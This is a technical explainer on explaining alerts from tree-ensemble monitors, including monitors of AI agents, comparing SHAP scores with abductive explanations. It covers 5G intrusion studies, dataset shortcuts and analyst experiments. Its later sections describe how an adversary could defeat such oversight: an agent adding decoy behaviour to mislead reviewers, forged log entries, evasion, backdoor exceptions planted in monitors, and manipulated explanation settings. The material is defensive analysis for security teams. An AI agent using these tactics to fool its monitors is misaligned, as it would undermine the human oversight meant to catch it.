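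Suppose a monitor raises an alert only when A and B are both 1. In the training data, each is 1 in 20% of sessions, and both are 1 in 16%. One tree tests A first, and an equivalent tree tests B first. The scores for an alert are:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that tests A first | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Path-dependent, tree that tests B first | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Background records, either tree | 0.42 | 0.42 |

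The difference arises when only one feature is known. If the tree tests A first and only A is known, the algorithm uses the training sessions with A=1, of which 80% also have B=1. If only B is known, the algorithm still reaches the test of A first and uses the overall share of sessions with A=1, which is 20%, even though A=1 is more common when B=1. Learning A therefore seems to matter much more than learning B.

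The path-dependent version therefore avoids the Saabas method's dependence on test order only when features are independent, and features in logs rarely are. The abductive explanation is {A, B} for both trees.

All three rows in the table have the correct total, 0.84, so checking the total would not reveal the difference. An analyst who wants reproducible scores should therefore record the version of TreeSHAP and the background data. For a monitor with few features, the analyst can also compare the scores with a direct calculation over every set of features.

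### Neural networks and language models

Neural networks are harder to explain exactly than trees of a similar size. Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. A solver can treat each unit as a switch with two positions, so a network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of positions. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* includes ReLU networks in its tests, so exact methods are possible for some of them. For larger networks, a guarantee that holds only near the case being explained is more realistic, because most switches can't change position there.

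Monitors built on language models are far larger than any ensemble in these benchmarks, and the definition of an abductive explanation is also poorly suited to them. Such a monitor might take an agent's log as text, with each word as a feature. A set of words would be sufficient only if the monitor still raised an alert whatever words made up the rest of the log, including a statement that the session was an authorised test. A sufficient set would therefore probably have to contain almost the whole log.

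A local guarantee is also hard to interpret for text. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and a proof might cover all small changes to those numbers. But replacing one word with another usually changes the numbers by much more, so the proof may not cover even a simple rewording. Sampling-based SHAP can still produce scores, but it must run a compute-intensive model many times for each alert.

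A security team could instead have a language model read the log and answer fixed questions, such as whether the agent read a credentials file, and have a tree ensemble combine the answers into a verdict. The team could then compute an exact explanation of how the ensemble reached its verdict from those answers. That explanation would be exact even if the language model had misread the log, so a reviewer would still have to check the answers in it against the log.

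## What comparisons on real alerts show

Software can compute either kind of explanation for a tree ensemble's alert in a fraction of a second, so researchers can compare the two on a trained monitor's alerts. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani did this for attacks on 5G mobile networks. Their study is the most direct evidence of how the explanations differ in practice, although the attacks came from research datasets and no analyst used the explanations. Experiments that gave explanations to people used SHAP and other scoring methods.

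### The 5G experiment

They trained an XGBoost monitor on each of three datasets. 5G-NIDD contains floods, which overwhelm a server with traffic, and scans, which look for open ports. MSA contains attacks on the signalling between phones and the network, such as attacks that force a phone to use weaker capabilities. PFCP contains attacks on a protocol that manages data sessions in the core of a 5G network.

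They then chose 268 correct alerts, few enough to check every explanation by hand, and spread them evenly over the attack types in each dataset. They computed SHAP scores with TreeSHAP and abductive explanations with VoTE-XAI, the tool by Törnblom and colleagues that checks ranges of values. Nadjm-Tehrani helped develop VoTE-XAI, so an independent replication would be valuable.

| Dataset | Features | Alerts explained | Features with a positive SHAP score | Features in one abductive explanation |
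|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 92 | 88 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| MSA | 478 | 80 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| PFCP | 83 | 100 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

The abductive explanations are shorter on all three datasets, but the SHAP counts include every feature with a positive score, however small. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani counted all of these features to avoid an arbitrary cut-off. Analysts usually see only the highest scores. If they saw the top six, SHAP would give the shorter list for MSA and one of similar length for PFCP.

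However, the six features with the highest SHAP scores may not force the alert, so it would be more useful to know how many are needed when features are added in order of score. VoTE-XAI could find this number with a few sufficiency checks per alert, but the study did not do so. Six would probably not be enough for MSA, where even the shorter explanations have 27 features. An explanation with 27 to 41 features is also a lot to read while other alerts are waiting.

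### Stability within an attack type

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani call explanations stable if they are similar for alerts of the same attack type. For SHAP, they recorded each feature's lowest, mean and highest score within each attack type. For abductive explanations, they tried to list all the explanations of each alert and calculated how often each feature appeared in them. They concluded that the abductive explanations were more stable.

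The two measures of stability are not comparable, because the one for SHAP counts changes in the size of a feature's score, while the one for abductive explanations records only whether the feature appears. In alerts for SYN floods, where an attacker sends a server huge numbers of requests to open a connection, the SHAP score for mean packet size ranged from 1.05 to 8.28. That counts as instability, but the score was always positive, so the feature would have been perfectly stable if the researchers had recorded only whether it appeared. Some variation in the SHAP scores would show up on either measure, since several MSA features scored zero for some alerts and well above zero for others of the same type.

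Frequencies can also make abductive explanations look more uniform than an analyst would find them. For PFCP, the shortest gap between outgoing packets appears in 93% to 100% of the explanations for almost every attack type, but the next most common features appear in only about a third. This counts as stable in the study because the frequencies are nearly the same for all four attack types. An analyst who reads one explanation per alert could still see different features each time.

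*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) measured stability differently, using traffic from internet-connected devices. The test changed a record slightly, kept the change only if the verdict stayed the same and the confidence moved by at most 0.05, and compared the SHAP scores before and after. For XGBoost, the scores largely kept their order and signs, but the top-ranked features changed more often than for a random forest.

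The same test would suit abductive explanations. Whether a set of features is sufficient and minimal depends only on those features' values, so an abductive explanation stays valid when only other features change.

### Features on which the methods disagree

To compare the methods directly, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani took the features that occur most often in abductive explanations and looked up their mean SHAP scores. These are some of their examples:

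| Dataset and attack | Feature | Share of abductive explanations | Mean SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD, SYN scan | Total bytes | 91.6% | 0 |
| 5G-NIDD, slow-rate attack | Ping request | 92.3% | 0.24 |
| MSA, authentication relay | Several groups of signalling fields | 100% | Under 0.07 |
| PFCP, duplicated session rules | Shortest gap between outgoing packets | 92.7% | 0.80 |
| PFCP, duplicated session rules | Return packets per second | 33.9% | 0.0023 |

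The two methods disagreed much less in the other direction, because all the features that SHAP ranked highest also occurred in abductive explanations. Critics of Shapley scores have shown that an irrelevant feature can rank first, but the study found no sign of this among the top features for each attack type. This is reassuring but not a strict test, because a feature is relevant if it occurs in even one abductive explanation, and many of these alerts have hundreds.

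Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani conclude that SHAP sometimes fails to highlight features that are critical for security. That conclusion depends on measuring importance by frequency. A feature that forces the alert by itself occurs in exactly one abductive explanation, because any larger set that contains it is not minimal. If the alert has 300 explanations, its frequency is 0.3%. The MSA frequencies also come from incomplete lists, because the researchers stopped the search after an hour.

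A feature can also occur in every abductive explanation when its value is completely ordinary. Suppose a monitor adds the points for two features and raises an alert when the total is above zero:

| Feature | Points for this flow | Points for background flows |
|---|---|---|
| P | +3 | −3 |
| Q | 0 | 0 for 999 in 1,000, and −5 for the other one |

P's SHAP score for the total is 6, while Q's is only 0.005 because almost every flow has the same value of Q. But the only abductive explanation is {P, Q}, since a free Q could take the rare value that lowers the total to −2. Both results are correct. P accounts for nearly all the difference from ordinary flows, but the alert is certain only if Q keeps its ordinary value.

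The ping feature may be a real example. It appears in 92% to 96% of explanations for slow-rate attacks and web request floods, but in only about 5% to 10% of those for scans and ping floods. Web requests do not use pings, so the feature's value in explanations for the first two attack types must be "no ping". The explanations probably include it only to rule out a record that is both a web request and a ping, which cannot occur.

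The time a server takes to answer a connection request raises the same doubt. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani point out that other researchers use it to detect SYN floods and scans, which supports the abductive explanations. But it also appears in most of the explanations for UDP and ICMP floods, even though those protocols don't use connection requests.

Their definition of an explanation includes no domain constraints, and adding some would show which of these features are still necessary.

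### Record numbers and other shortcuts

For 5G-NIDD, a feature called Seq is important under both methods. It has the highest SHAP scores overall, with means between 3.1 and 4.3, and it appears in every abductive explanation for seven of the eight attack types and in 85% of those for the eighth. Offset also ranks highly with both methods. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani describe Seq as a flow's sequence number and Offset as a packet-header value used when packets are split.

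Both features are probably by-products of how the dataset was made. *5G-NIDD* (Samarakoon, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2022) describes using Argus, a program that converts captured packets into flow records. Debian's manual page for the program that reads these records, *RA(1)*, defines "seq" as Argus's own sequence number and "offset" as the record's position in the file, in bytes. In *Attribute clarification*, a message to the Argus mailing list, the program's developer explains that the sequence number goes up with each record and helps users notice lost data (Carter, 2019). The researcher who had asked about it concluded that it would bias a model of network traffic and should be left out.

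If the dataset's columns are these Argus fields, as their names strongly suggest, two of the monitor's most influential features describe where a record was stored. That location could still predict attacks in this dataset, because Samarakoon and colleagues captured each attack in a separate session and joined the files afterwards. Each denial-of-service session lasted half an hour, with ordinary traffic throughout and attacks only in the middle. A flood creates far more records than a few phones do, so a long run of record numbers could consist almost entirely of attacks, and a decision tree can learn such a range with only two thresholds.

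Samarakoon and colleagues removed addresses and ports because these could identify an attack uniquely, but they kept Seq and Offset. These two features came first and second in their statistical ranking of how well each feature separates malicious flows from benign ones. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also list a flow's start time among the features in the explanations. Start time could be another shortcut, because the attacks followed a timetable.

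They split the records at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, so records from the same session could end up in both parts. The monitor's 99.97% accuracy therefore doesn't show that it would detect the same attacks on another network. To find out, someone would have to retrain it without these features and test it on sessions with no records in the training data.

The PFCP monitor receives the source and destination addresses as features, and both are among the features with the highest SHAP scores. If the attacks came from only a few machines, the monitor may have learned to recognise those machines. The SHAP scores make this problem easier to notice, since the study's summary of the most important features in the abductive explanations doesn't include the addresses.

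Shortcuts like these also affect other datasets. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) found artefacts linked to addresses and timestamps in a recent dataset of traffic from connected devices. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, warns that many studies in the field report biased and over-optimistic results. Monitors for AI agents could learn similar shortcuts, for example if developers recorded all the harmful sessions on the same day.

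Both explanation methods correctly include Seq, because the monitor depends on it. A proof that certain values force an alert is still valid when one of them is a record number, but it gives a responder no information about the attack. The explanations are more useful to developers, who can look up what the highest-ranked features mean and remove any that would not work on a live network.

The shortcuts also weaken the comparison between the methods. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani judge the explanations partly by how well they match what experts know about each attack. If the monitor has learned to rely on record numbers, an explanation that matches expert knowledge may describe the monitor less accurately.

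### Run times

The speed comparison used a separate set of 3,600 alerts. VoTE-XAI took between 0.001 and 0.002 seconds to find one abductive explanation, while TreeSHAP took about 0.03 seconds. This confirms that VoTE-XAI can handle trees ten levels deep, which are too deep for methods based on logical formulas.

Finding all the abductive explanations took 0.5 to 9 seconds per alert for 5G-NIDD and 0.6 to 1.8 seconds for PFCP. For MSA, it took about 17 hours per attack type, or roughly two hours per alert. A security team could therefore have the full list within seconds for the two smaller monitors, but could use it only in a later investigation for the largest one.

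TreeSHAP's time hardly changed between 83 and 478 features, so much of it may be a fixed startup time for each calculation. Tolay ran TreeSHAP on 5,000 records at once, which took 1.471 seconds for an XGBoost model (about 0.0003 seconds per record) and 700.759 seconds for a random forest (about 0.14 seconds per record). The data and models differ from those in the 5G study, so these figures do not show which method is faster, but they suggest that the type of model and the number of records processed together can affect computing time more than the choice between SHAP and VoTE-XAI. For a single alert, computing either explanation takes much less time than reading it.

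### Explanations of false alerts

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also examined all 37 false alerts from the 5G-NIDD monitor. The highest SHAP scores were mostly for features such as total bytes, packet size and time to live, a counter in each packet that limits how far it can travel. The abductive explanations often included Seq but left out features of the return path and the connection exchange, which were common in explanations of real attacks. The researchers suggest that these flows were harmless bursts of traffic that resembled a flood, and that an expert could give lower priority to alerts whose explanations lack those features.

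That is a reasonable hypothesis, but it comes from the same 37 cases and was not tested on others. Even a small error rate would make it dangerous as a rule for dismissing alerts. If 1% of the 147,306 correct alerts in the test data also lacked these features, the rule would dismiss about 1,473 real attacks along with the 37 false alerts. The features may also be unreliable signs, because the explanations for UDP floods include a connection exchange that UDP does not have.

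The study did not examine the MSA monitor's 34 false alerts. The test data contained only 186 harmless records, so the monitor wrongly flagged 18% of them, compared with 0.04% for the 5G-NIDD monitor. At a rate of 18%, the earlier example of a million sessions with 100 attacks would produce about 180,000 false alerts. Explanations of false alerts would be more informative about everyday work than explanations of alerts already known to be correct.

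### Disagreement between SHAP and LIME

Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025), in *I Choose You*, compared two scoring methods, SHAP and LIME, using a random forest and a neural network trained on each of three intrusion datasets. They counted how many of the top five features the two methods shared with the same sign, and how many matched in order before the first difference.

Agreement depended heavily on the dataset. For the random forest on Edge-IIoTset, a collection of traffic from connected devices, the two methods chose almost the same five features. They agreed less on the other two datasets, and less on the order of the features than on which to include.

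Dietz and colleagues suspected that correlated features were responsible. If two features contain nearly the same information, the methods can choose different ones and both be right. They therefore tried six ways of selecting ten features before training. This raised agreement as expected on artificial data with duplicated features, but the gains on real traffic were usually small, and agreement sometimes fell. On one dataset, the selection method that most raised agreement for the neural network also lowered the network's performance by about 5%.

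They warn that agreement can be misleading. A few highly predictive, correlated features may explain why the methods agreed so well on Edge-IIoTset. The 5G study has the same risk, since SHAP and VoTE-XAI agree on Seq, a feature that is probably an artefact. Agreement between explanations can support a claim about which features a monitor uses, but it can't show that those features are signs of an attack.

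Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, used alerts that a working security centre at Tallinn University of Technology collected over 60 days in 2022. A neural network classified groups of alerts as important or irrelevant, and the researchers explained its decisions with SHAP, LIME and two methods designed for neural networks. One of those two, DeepLIFT, did best on their measures of explanation quality.

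The centre's analysts named five features they use to judge an alert, such as how often its rule fires each day and how similar it is to earlier alerts. Kalakoti and colleagues report a strong match between these and the features the explanations ranked highly. The match suggests that the network uses sensible information. It is weaker evidence that the explanations are accurate, because an accurate explanation of a badly trained network should not match the analysts' list.

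### Whether explanations help people judge alerts

The most relevant experiment with professionals is about reviewing payments for fraud, which has much in common with alert triage. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues asked three experienced fraud analysts to accept or decline 1,300 real transactions from an online retailer. A tree ensemble had scored each transaction, and the researchers chose only those with uncertain scores. Half were fraudulent, so guessing would be right about half the time.

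The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data and the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a program based on the Saabas method.

| Information shown | Transactions | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
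|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

The model's score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Adding a SHAP explanation restored most of the lost accuracy and kept almost all of the gain in speed. However, the differences in accuracy between the explanation groups and the two groups without explanations were not statistically significant. With 300 decisions, the margin of error for the SHAP result is more than five percentage points.

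All the analysts saw the data-only transactions first and the explanations last, so practice or tiredness could account for part of the change. The lower accuracy with the score may also be specific to cases near the model's threshold, where the score provides little information.

Missed frauds are the more serious concern for a security team. The analysts caught 31% of frauds with SHAP and 36% with just the data, although this difference could be due to chance. They also declined fewer legitimate payments with SHAP. An explanation that makes people dismiss more alerts, both true and false, would save time but let more attacks through.

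The experiment also can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing any plausible list of reasons. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) was designed to address this, using the same three explanation methods and again involving three professional fraud analysts. One hypothesis was that explanations from an improvised method would be worse than those from the established ones. If analysts did equally well with both, the features in the explanation would not be what helped them.

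In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that learns which groups of features, such as packet counts or payload information, are useful for each kind of intrusion alert. Thirteen people who were not security analysts classified alerts by attack type, sometimes with all the features and sometimes with only those the assistant chose. With the assistant's selection, their accuracy improved by 21.1% and they took 24% less time. Results were mixed when they could also change the selection themselves.

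This result supports the idea that a short, well-chosen list of features helps people without specialist knowledge. The display used SHAP to present evidence for and against each type of attack, but the experiment varied which features people saw, so it doesn't show that SHAP helps. It also doesn't show that a minimal sufficient set would be the right short list, because the assistant learned which features to show from simulated analysts that earned rewards for correct and confident classifications.

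None of these experiments gave people abductive explanations, and none used alerts about AI agents. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani leave user studies to future work, but they mention a separate experiment in which a language model turned logic-based explanations into suggested countermeasures. They checked the suggestions against an expert-written catalogue of 5G threats, with encouraging results.

A direct test would give analysts the same mix of correct and false alerts and randomly assign each alert an abductive explanation, the top SHAP scores, an uninformative list or no explanation. It should count missed attacks separately from false alarms, because an explanation could reduce one while increasing the other.

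## What stays reliable under an adversary

The attackers in those experiments never adapted to the monitor, and nobody tried to mislead the people reading the explanations. A real adversary might do both, and might control the inputs, the monitor or the explanation procedure. Each kind of control leaves different parts of the two explanations reliable.

### Decoys in the inputs

Suppose the agent behind the midday alert wants to draw attention away from the credentials file. It does the same things at night instead, so C changes from 0 to 1. With each feature on half the time in the background, the explanations change as follows:

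| | Midday, C=0 | Night, C=1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanations | {A, B} | {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} |
| SHAP score of A, unknown host | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| SHAP score of B, credentials file | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| SHAP score of C, hours of activity | −1/6 | 1/6 |

{A, B} still forces the alert, because changing other features can't make a correct abductive explanation false. But the change creates two new explanations. A tool that reports only one may now give {A, C}, and a reviewer who reads "unknown host, out of hours" may think the session is an overnight software update.

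SHAP scores have no such protection. The scores of A and B halve even though neither value changes. But a reviewer given all three scores will still see the credentials file, so in this small example the full list of scores is less misleading than one abductive explanation.

More decoys make both methods worse. Suppose a monitor has ten yes/no features, all equally common in the background, and raises an alert when at least two are 1. An agent that switches on all ten creates 45 abductive explanations. Only one is {A, B}, and 28 contain neither A nor B. All ten SHAP scores are equal, so a list of the top five could leave out both A and B.

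Decoys have drawbacks for the adversary. The night alert is harder to avoid than the midday one, and in the boosted version of the monitor its higher total moves it up the queue. A decoy helps the adversary most when it carries a lot of weight in the monitor but looks innocent to a person.

### Forged readings

Both methods explain an alert in terms of the values the monitor received. If someone adds a false log entry of an agent reading the credentials file, the monitor may raise an alert. {A, B} will then be a valid proof and the SHAP scores will be correct, but both will be based on a forged value, so neither will help establish whether the agent read the file.

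An abductive explanation reduces how much a reviewer has to check. If the readings of A and B are genuine, the alert would have fired whatever the true value of C, so the reviewer needs to verify only two readings. Each SHAP score can depend on every feature value, so confirming the scores may require verifying all of them. For the 5G monitor with 83 features, an abductive explanation would leave four to six readings to verify. An inflated explanation also holds when those readings are wrong, as long as the true values stay within its ranges.

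### Attacks that raise no alert

Neither method can explain an alert that the monitor never raised. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) compares two ways a monitor can miss an attack. The attacker may have altered a known attack, or the attack may belong to a family absent from the training data. Each monitor's threshold allowed about 1% false alarms.

Zaro let the attacker alter 42 of the 82 features, mostly those that depend on what the attacker's own machine sends. An exact solver then searched for any alteration within a set limit that would avoid an alert. The widest limit let the attacker multiply a typical feature by about five.

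| Type of attack | Caught by the random forest | Caught by XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, whatever the alteration within the limit | at least 98.8% | at least 99.3% |
| Unseen families, average of six | 76.2% | 40.2% |
| Unseen port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% |
| Unseen password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% |

The first row is a proof about the monitor, but it doesn't cover new kinds of attack. Detection of those also depended on chance. In five runs that differed in the random sample of training data, the random forest caught 81% to 85% of unseen port scans twice and 23% to 26% three times. On a second dataset, the averages for unseen families were higher, at 83.3% and 71.0%.

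Other monitors may be much easier to evade. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) found that low-effort changes to a few features were usually enough to evade phishing detectors that performed very well on unaltered data.

Abductive explanations give a related guarantee, because an attacker has to change at least one feature in each of them to avoid an alert. If the features outside the attacker's control are sufficient for the alert on their own, no change the attacker makes, however large, can prevent it. A solver can test this with one check per alert.

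That check could also confirm or refute Zaro's unverified suspicion that the tree ensembles resist alteration because many of their tests use features that the attacker cannot change. For each attack, the solver would determine whether fixing the other 40 features forces the alert. High SHAP scores on those features would be some evidence for Zaro's explanation, but they would not rule out an evasion.

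### Explaining clean verdicts

A security team can look for blind spots by explaining some "no alert" verdicts. Suppose an agent reads the credentials file during office hours and contacts only known hosts, so A=0, B=1 and C=0. The abductive explanation of this verdict is {A, C}, so the monitor never raises an alert about an agent that contacts only known hosts and acts only during office hours, whether or not it reads the credentials file.

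The SHAP scores for the same verdict are −1/3 each for A and C, and +1/6 for B. They show that reading the file counted towards an alert, but they don't show that reading it never makes a difference in sessions of this kind.

Random samples of clean verdicts are better for finding such rules than for finding individual attacks. In the earlier example of a million sessions with 100 attacks, the monitor misses one attack and gives about 990,000 clean verdicts. A sample of 1,000 of those verdicts has about a one in a thousand chance of including the missed attack. But an abductive explanation applies to every session that shares its feature values, so a few explanations may describe a large part of what the monitor ignores, though someone still has to recognise that a rule is dangerous.

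### Flagging likely evasion

A team can also choose which verdicts to examine by looking for signs of manipulation. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2024), in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, built a tool called Iceman to do this. It uses VoTE, the verifier that VoTE-XAI is based on.

Before deployment, VoTE finds all the regions near each correctly classified training and validation case where the monitor's verdict would reverse. Iceman compares each new case with these regions, giving more weight to the features that most affect the monitor's verdicts. If the match is close, Iceman marks a clean verdict as a likely evasion or an alert as a likely false alarm.

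Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested Iceman on two datasets of network traffic and two of messages inside cars, using equal numbers of manipulated and ordinary cases. They compared it with OC-Score, which also detects evasion, and with GROOT, which trains forests that are harder to evade.

| Dataset | Accuracy, Iceman | Accuracy, OC-Score | Accuracy, GROOT | Time to find Iceman's regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
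| APA-DDoS (network) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 33 minutes |
| CIC-IoT-2023 (network) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 37 minutes |
| HCRL-Survival-Analysis (car) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 132 minutes |
| CIC-IoV-2024 (car) | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 155 minutes |

Iceman checked cases 5 to 115 times faster than OC-Score, and the step timed in the last column runs only once each time the team trains the monitor. Iceman also recognised all the existing false alarms in the three datasets that had any (7,552 to 11,520 in each), but that count excludes any new false alarms it creates. On CIC-IoT-2023 its false positive rate was 4%, which would mean 40,000 false alarms in a million harmless sessions.

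The manipulations in these tests were also very small, between 0.01% and 0.5% of each feature's range, and larger changes may move an input outside the stored regions. The researchers tuned Iceman's threshold separately for each dataset.

Iceman's flags are weaker evidence than the proofs behind them. VoTE guarantees that every case inside a region has the opposite verdict, but Iceman stores the ranges for each feature separately, so a case can match ranges from different regions without falling inside any one region. If the flags can downgrade alerts, an adversary can also attack Iceman as well as the monitor, so a team might let the flags add clean verdicts to the queue but not remove alerts from it.

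### Explanation size as a sign of tampering

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that manipulated inputs had longer explanations. They computed distance-restricted explanations for a neural network that reads handwritten digits, using images of 784 pixels. These are the average numbers of pixels in an explanation:

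| Image | Network reads the digit correctly | Network misreads the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 177 | 399 |
| Manipulated | 466 | 562 |

This is probably because a manipulated image lies closer to the boundary between two verdicts, so more pixels have to stay fixed to keep the verdict from changing. Explanation size also helped detect images that weren't digits. It scored 93% for photographs of objects and animals and 98% for traffic signs, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

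A long explanation doesn't necessarily mean that someone tampered with the image, because original images that the network misread also had long ones. Length also depends on the verifier, which has to keep any pixel it can't prove irrelevant, so *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines the best explanation relative to a particular verifier. A team could therefore compare lengths only if the same verifier computed the explanations with the same settings.

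Both studies used neural networks, and the signal may not carry over to tree ensembles. In the three-feature monitor, every abductive explanation still has two features under the night decoy, so explanation size cannot be used to detect the decoy.

SHAP scores can also shift under manipulation. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) uses SHAP to explain a neural network that identifies types of radio signal. As the manipulation grew stronger, the Shapley values fell and more of them became negative.

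Wang and Jia (2026) prove in *EnsembleSHAP* that certain scores must expose an attack. Their method applies to ensembles in which one model classifies many random subsets of the words in a text and the most common result becomes the final verdict. A word's score depends on how often the model reaches that verdict on subsets that contain the word.

An attacker who alters a few words can change only the votes of subsets that contain an altered word. The attacker must change enough of those votes to overturn the majority, which tends to raise the altered words' scores. Wang and Jia use this to derive a minimum number of altered words that must be among the highest-scoring words. In a test on film reviews with planted words, the five highest-scoring words included 89% of the planted words, compared with 49% for Shapley values computed on the underlying model.

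The proof depends on the random subsets, so it doesn't cover SHAP scores for an ordinary random forest or XGBoost monitor. It also concerns attacks that have already changed the verdict. If an attack turns an alert into a clean verdict, the scores are useful only if someone explains that verdict.

### A planted exception in the monitor

An adversary who controls the monitor can add an exception without changing its ordinary behaviour. Suppose the three-feature monitor receives a fourth yes/no feature, D, which is almost always 0, and the adversary alters the monitor so that it never raises an alert when D is 1. The monitor will still pass tests on ordinary sessions.

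The table compares the midday alert with an otherwise identical session in which D is 1. In the background, D is 1 in one session in 1,000, and the other features are on half the time.

| Session | Verdict | Abductive explanation | SHAP score of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A=1, B=1, C=0, D=0 | Alert | {A, B, D} | 0.0007 |
| A=1, B=1, C=0, D=1 | No alert | {D} | −0.69 |

Both methods expose the exception if someone explains the clean verdict in the second row. The abductive explanation also exposes it in the first row, before anyone has used the exception, because if D were left free, it could be 1 and cancel the alert. D's SHAP score in the first row is close to zero, or exactly zero if the background has no session with D=1.

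A reviewer still has to notice D, which is easy among three features but harder among the 27 to 41 in explanations for the largest 5G monitor. Some features in such explanations may only exclude records that cannot occur, and D would look like one of those features. If software learns from the training data a domain constraint that D is always 0, the solver ignores sessions with D=1 and the explanation shrinks to {A, B}, which removes the warning.

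Planted exceptions are a realistic concern when another company trains the monitor. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) showed that someone who can alter the training data can plant an exception that lets attacks past an intrusion detector. They found that visual explanations could help people spot the exception in any type of classifier, but that common defences failed to remove it from neural networks. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) proposes another way to find and remove such exceptions, also aimed at intrusion detection.

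Some exceptions may be impossible to find in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can hide changes that nobody can feasibly discover without a secret key. Even a solver, which works from the model's structure, could run out of time on such a model. It would then have to keep every feature it could not prove unnecessary, so the explanation would remain sufficient but might be too long to be useful.

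### Models that treat SHAP's queries differently

A dishonest supplier can exploit the unrealistic records that SHAP with independent draws feeds to the monitor. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes earlier work in which a model that discriminated on real cases appeared fair in its SHAP explanations because it behaved differently on other inputs.

Strange behaviour on impossible records can't keep a decisive feature out of an abductive explanation. If changing one feature alone reverses the verdict, every abductive explanation must include that feature, whatever the monitor does on other records. But the strange behaviour can still make the explanation longer, and a supplier could use this to bury the decisive feature in a long list.

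SHAP also has defences. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes methods that draw replacement values from records close to the case, and others that discard abnormal queries before computing the scores. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) presents a test for whether a model treats the explainer's queries differently from ordinary ones. The test needs only a small percentage of the queries. The paper also suggests mixing queries about different cases, so that the model can't detect that a series of them comes from an explainer.

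### The choice of explanation and the choice of background

Someone who controls only the explanation procedure can choose which abductive explanation to report or which background data to use for SHAP. Choosing among correct abductive explanations cannot produce a false statement, but each of the three night explanations leaves out one relevant feature. No choice of abductive explanation can add an irrelevant feature or leave out one that every explanation contains.

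The choice of background data has no such fixed list of options, but it does have a limit. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, prove this for the expected output with some features fixed, which is the quantity from which SHAP with independent draws computes its scores. If the output always lies between −B and B, then:

> change in the expected output ≤ 2B × d

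Here, d is the total variation distance between the old and new backgrounds, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a supplier replaces 5% of the background records, d is at most 0.05.

A similar limit applies to SHAP scores. Suppose the output is 1 for an alert and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1/2 from every output does not change the scores and makes B equal to 1/2, so the expected output can change by at most d. Each SHAP score is an average of differences between two expected outputs, so it can change by at most 2d. Replacing 5% of the background can therefore change a score by at most 0.1. That is too little to hide feature A or feature B at midday, where both score 1/3, but it could reorder features with similar scores. The limit is much weaker if the scores explain the trees' total, which may have a much wider range.

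*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* also describes an attack in which a supplier selects background data that look representative but lower one feature's score. Its experiments show that ordinary choices in preparing the data can change the scores too. Those choices are harder to object to, because an honest analyst might make them.

### Removing the supplier's choice

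A customer can ask for every abductive explanation. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* notes that the hitting-set duality has led to efficient ways of listing them, but the list may still be too long to read. Cooper and Amgoud show that ignoring domain constraints can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations, which also gives a supplier more to choose from if it shows only some of them.

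It takes less work for the customer to set the order in which the deletion algorithm tests the features. Anyone with the model can then reproduce the result. If the customer puts B last for the night alert, the result is {A, B} or {B, C}, so the supplier has to mention the credentials file. Putting a feature last won't keep it in the result for every monitor, because the algorithm still drops it if the features already kept are sufficient.

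For SHAP, the customer should approve the settings before the alert occurs and keep a digital fingerprint of the background data. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions, but reporting them afterwards isn't enough when the supplier has an interest in the result. The supplier could try twenty background datasets, choose the one that gives the scores it prefers, and describe that one accurately.

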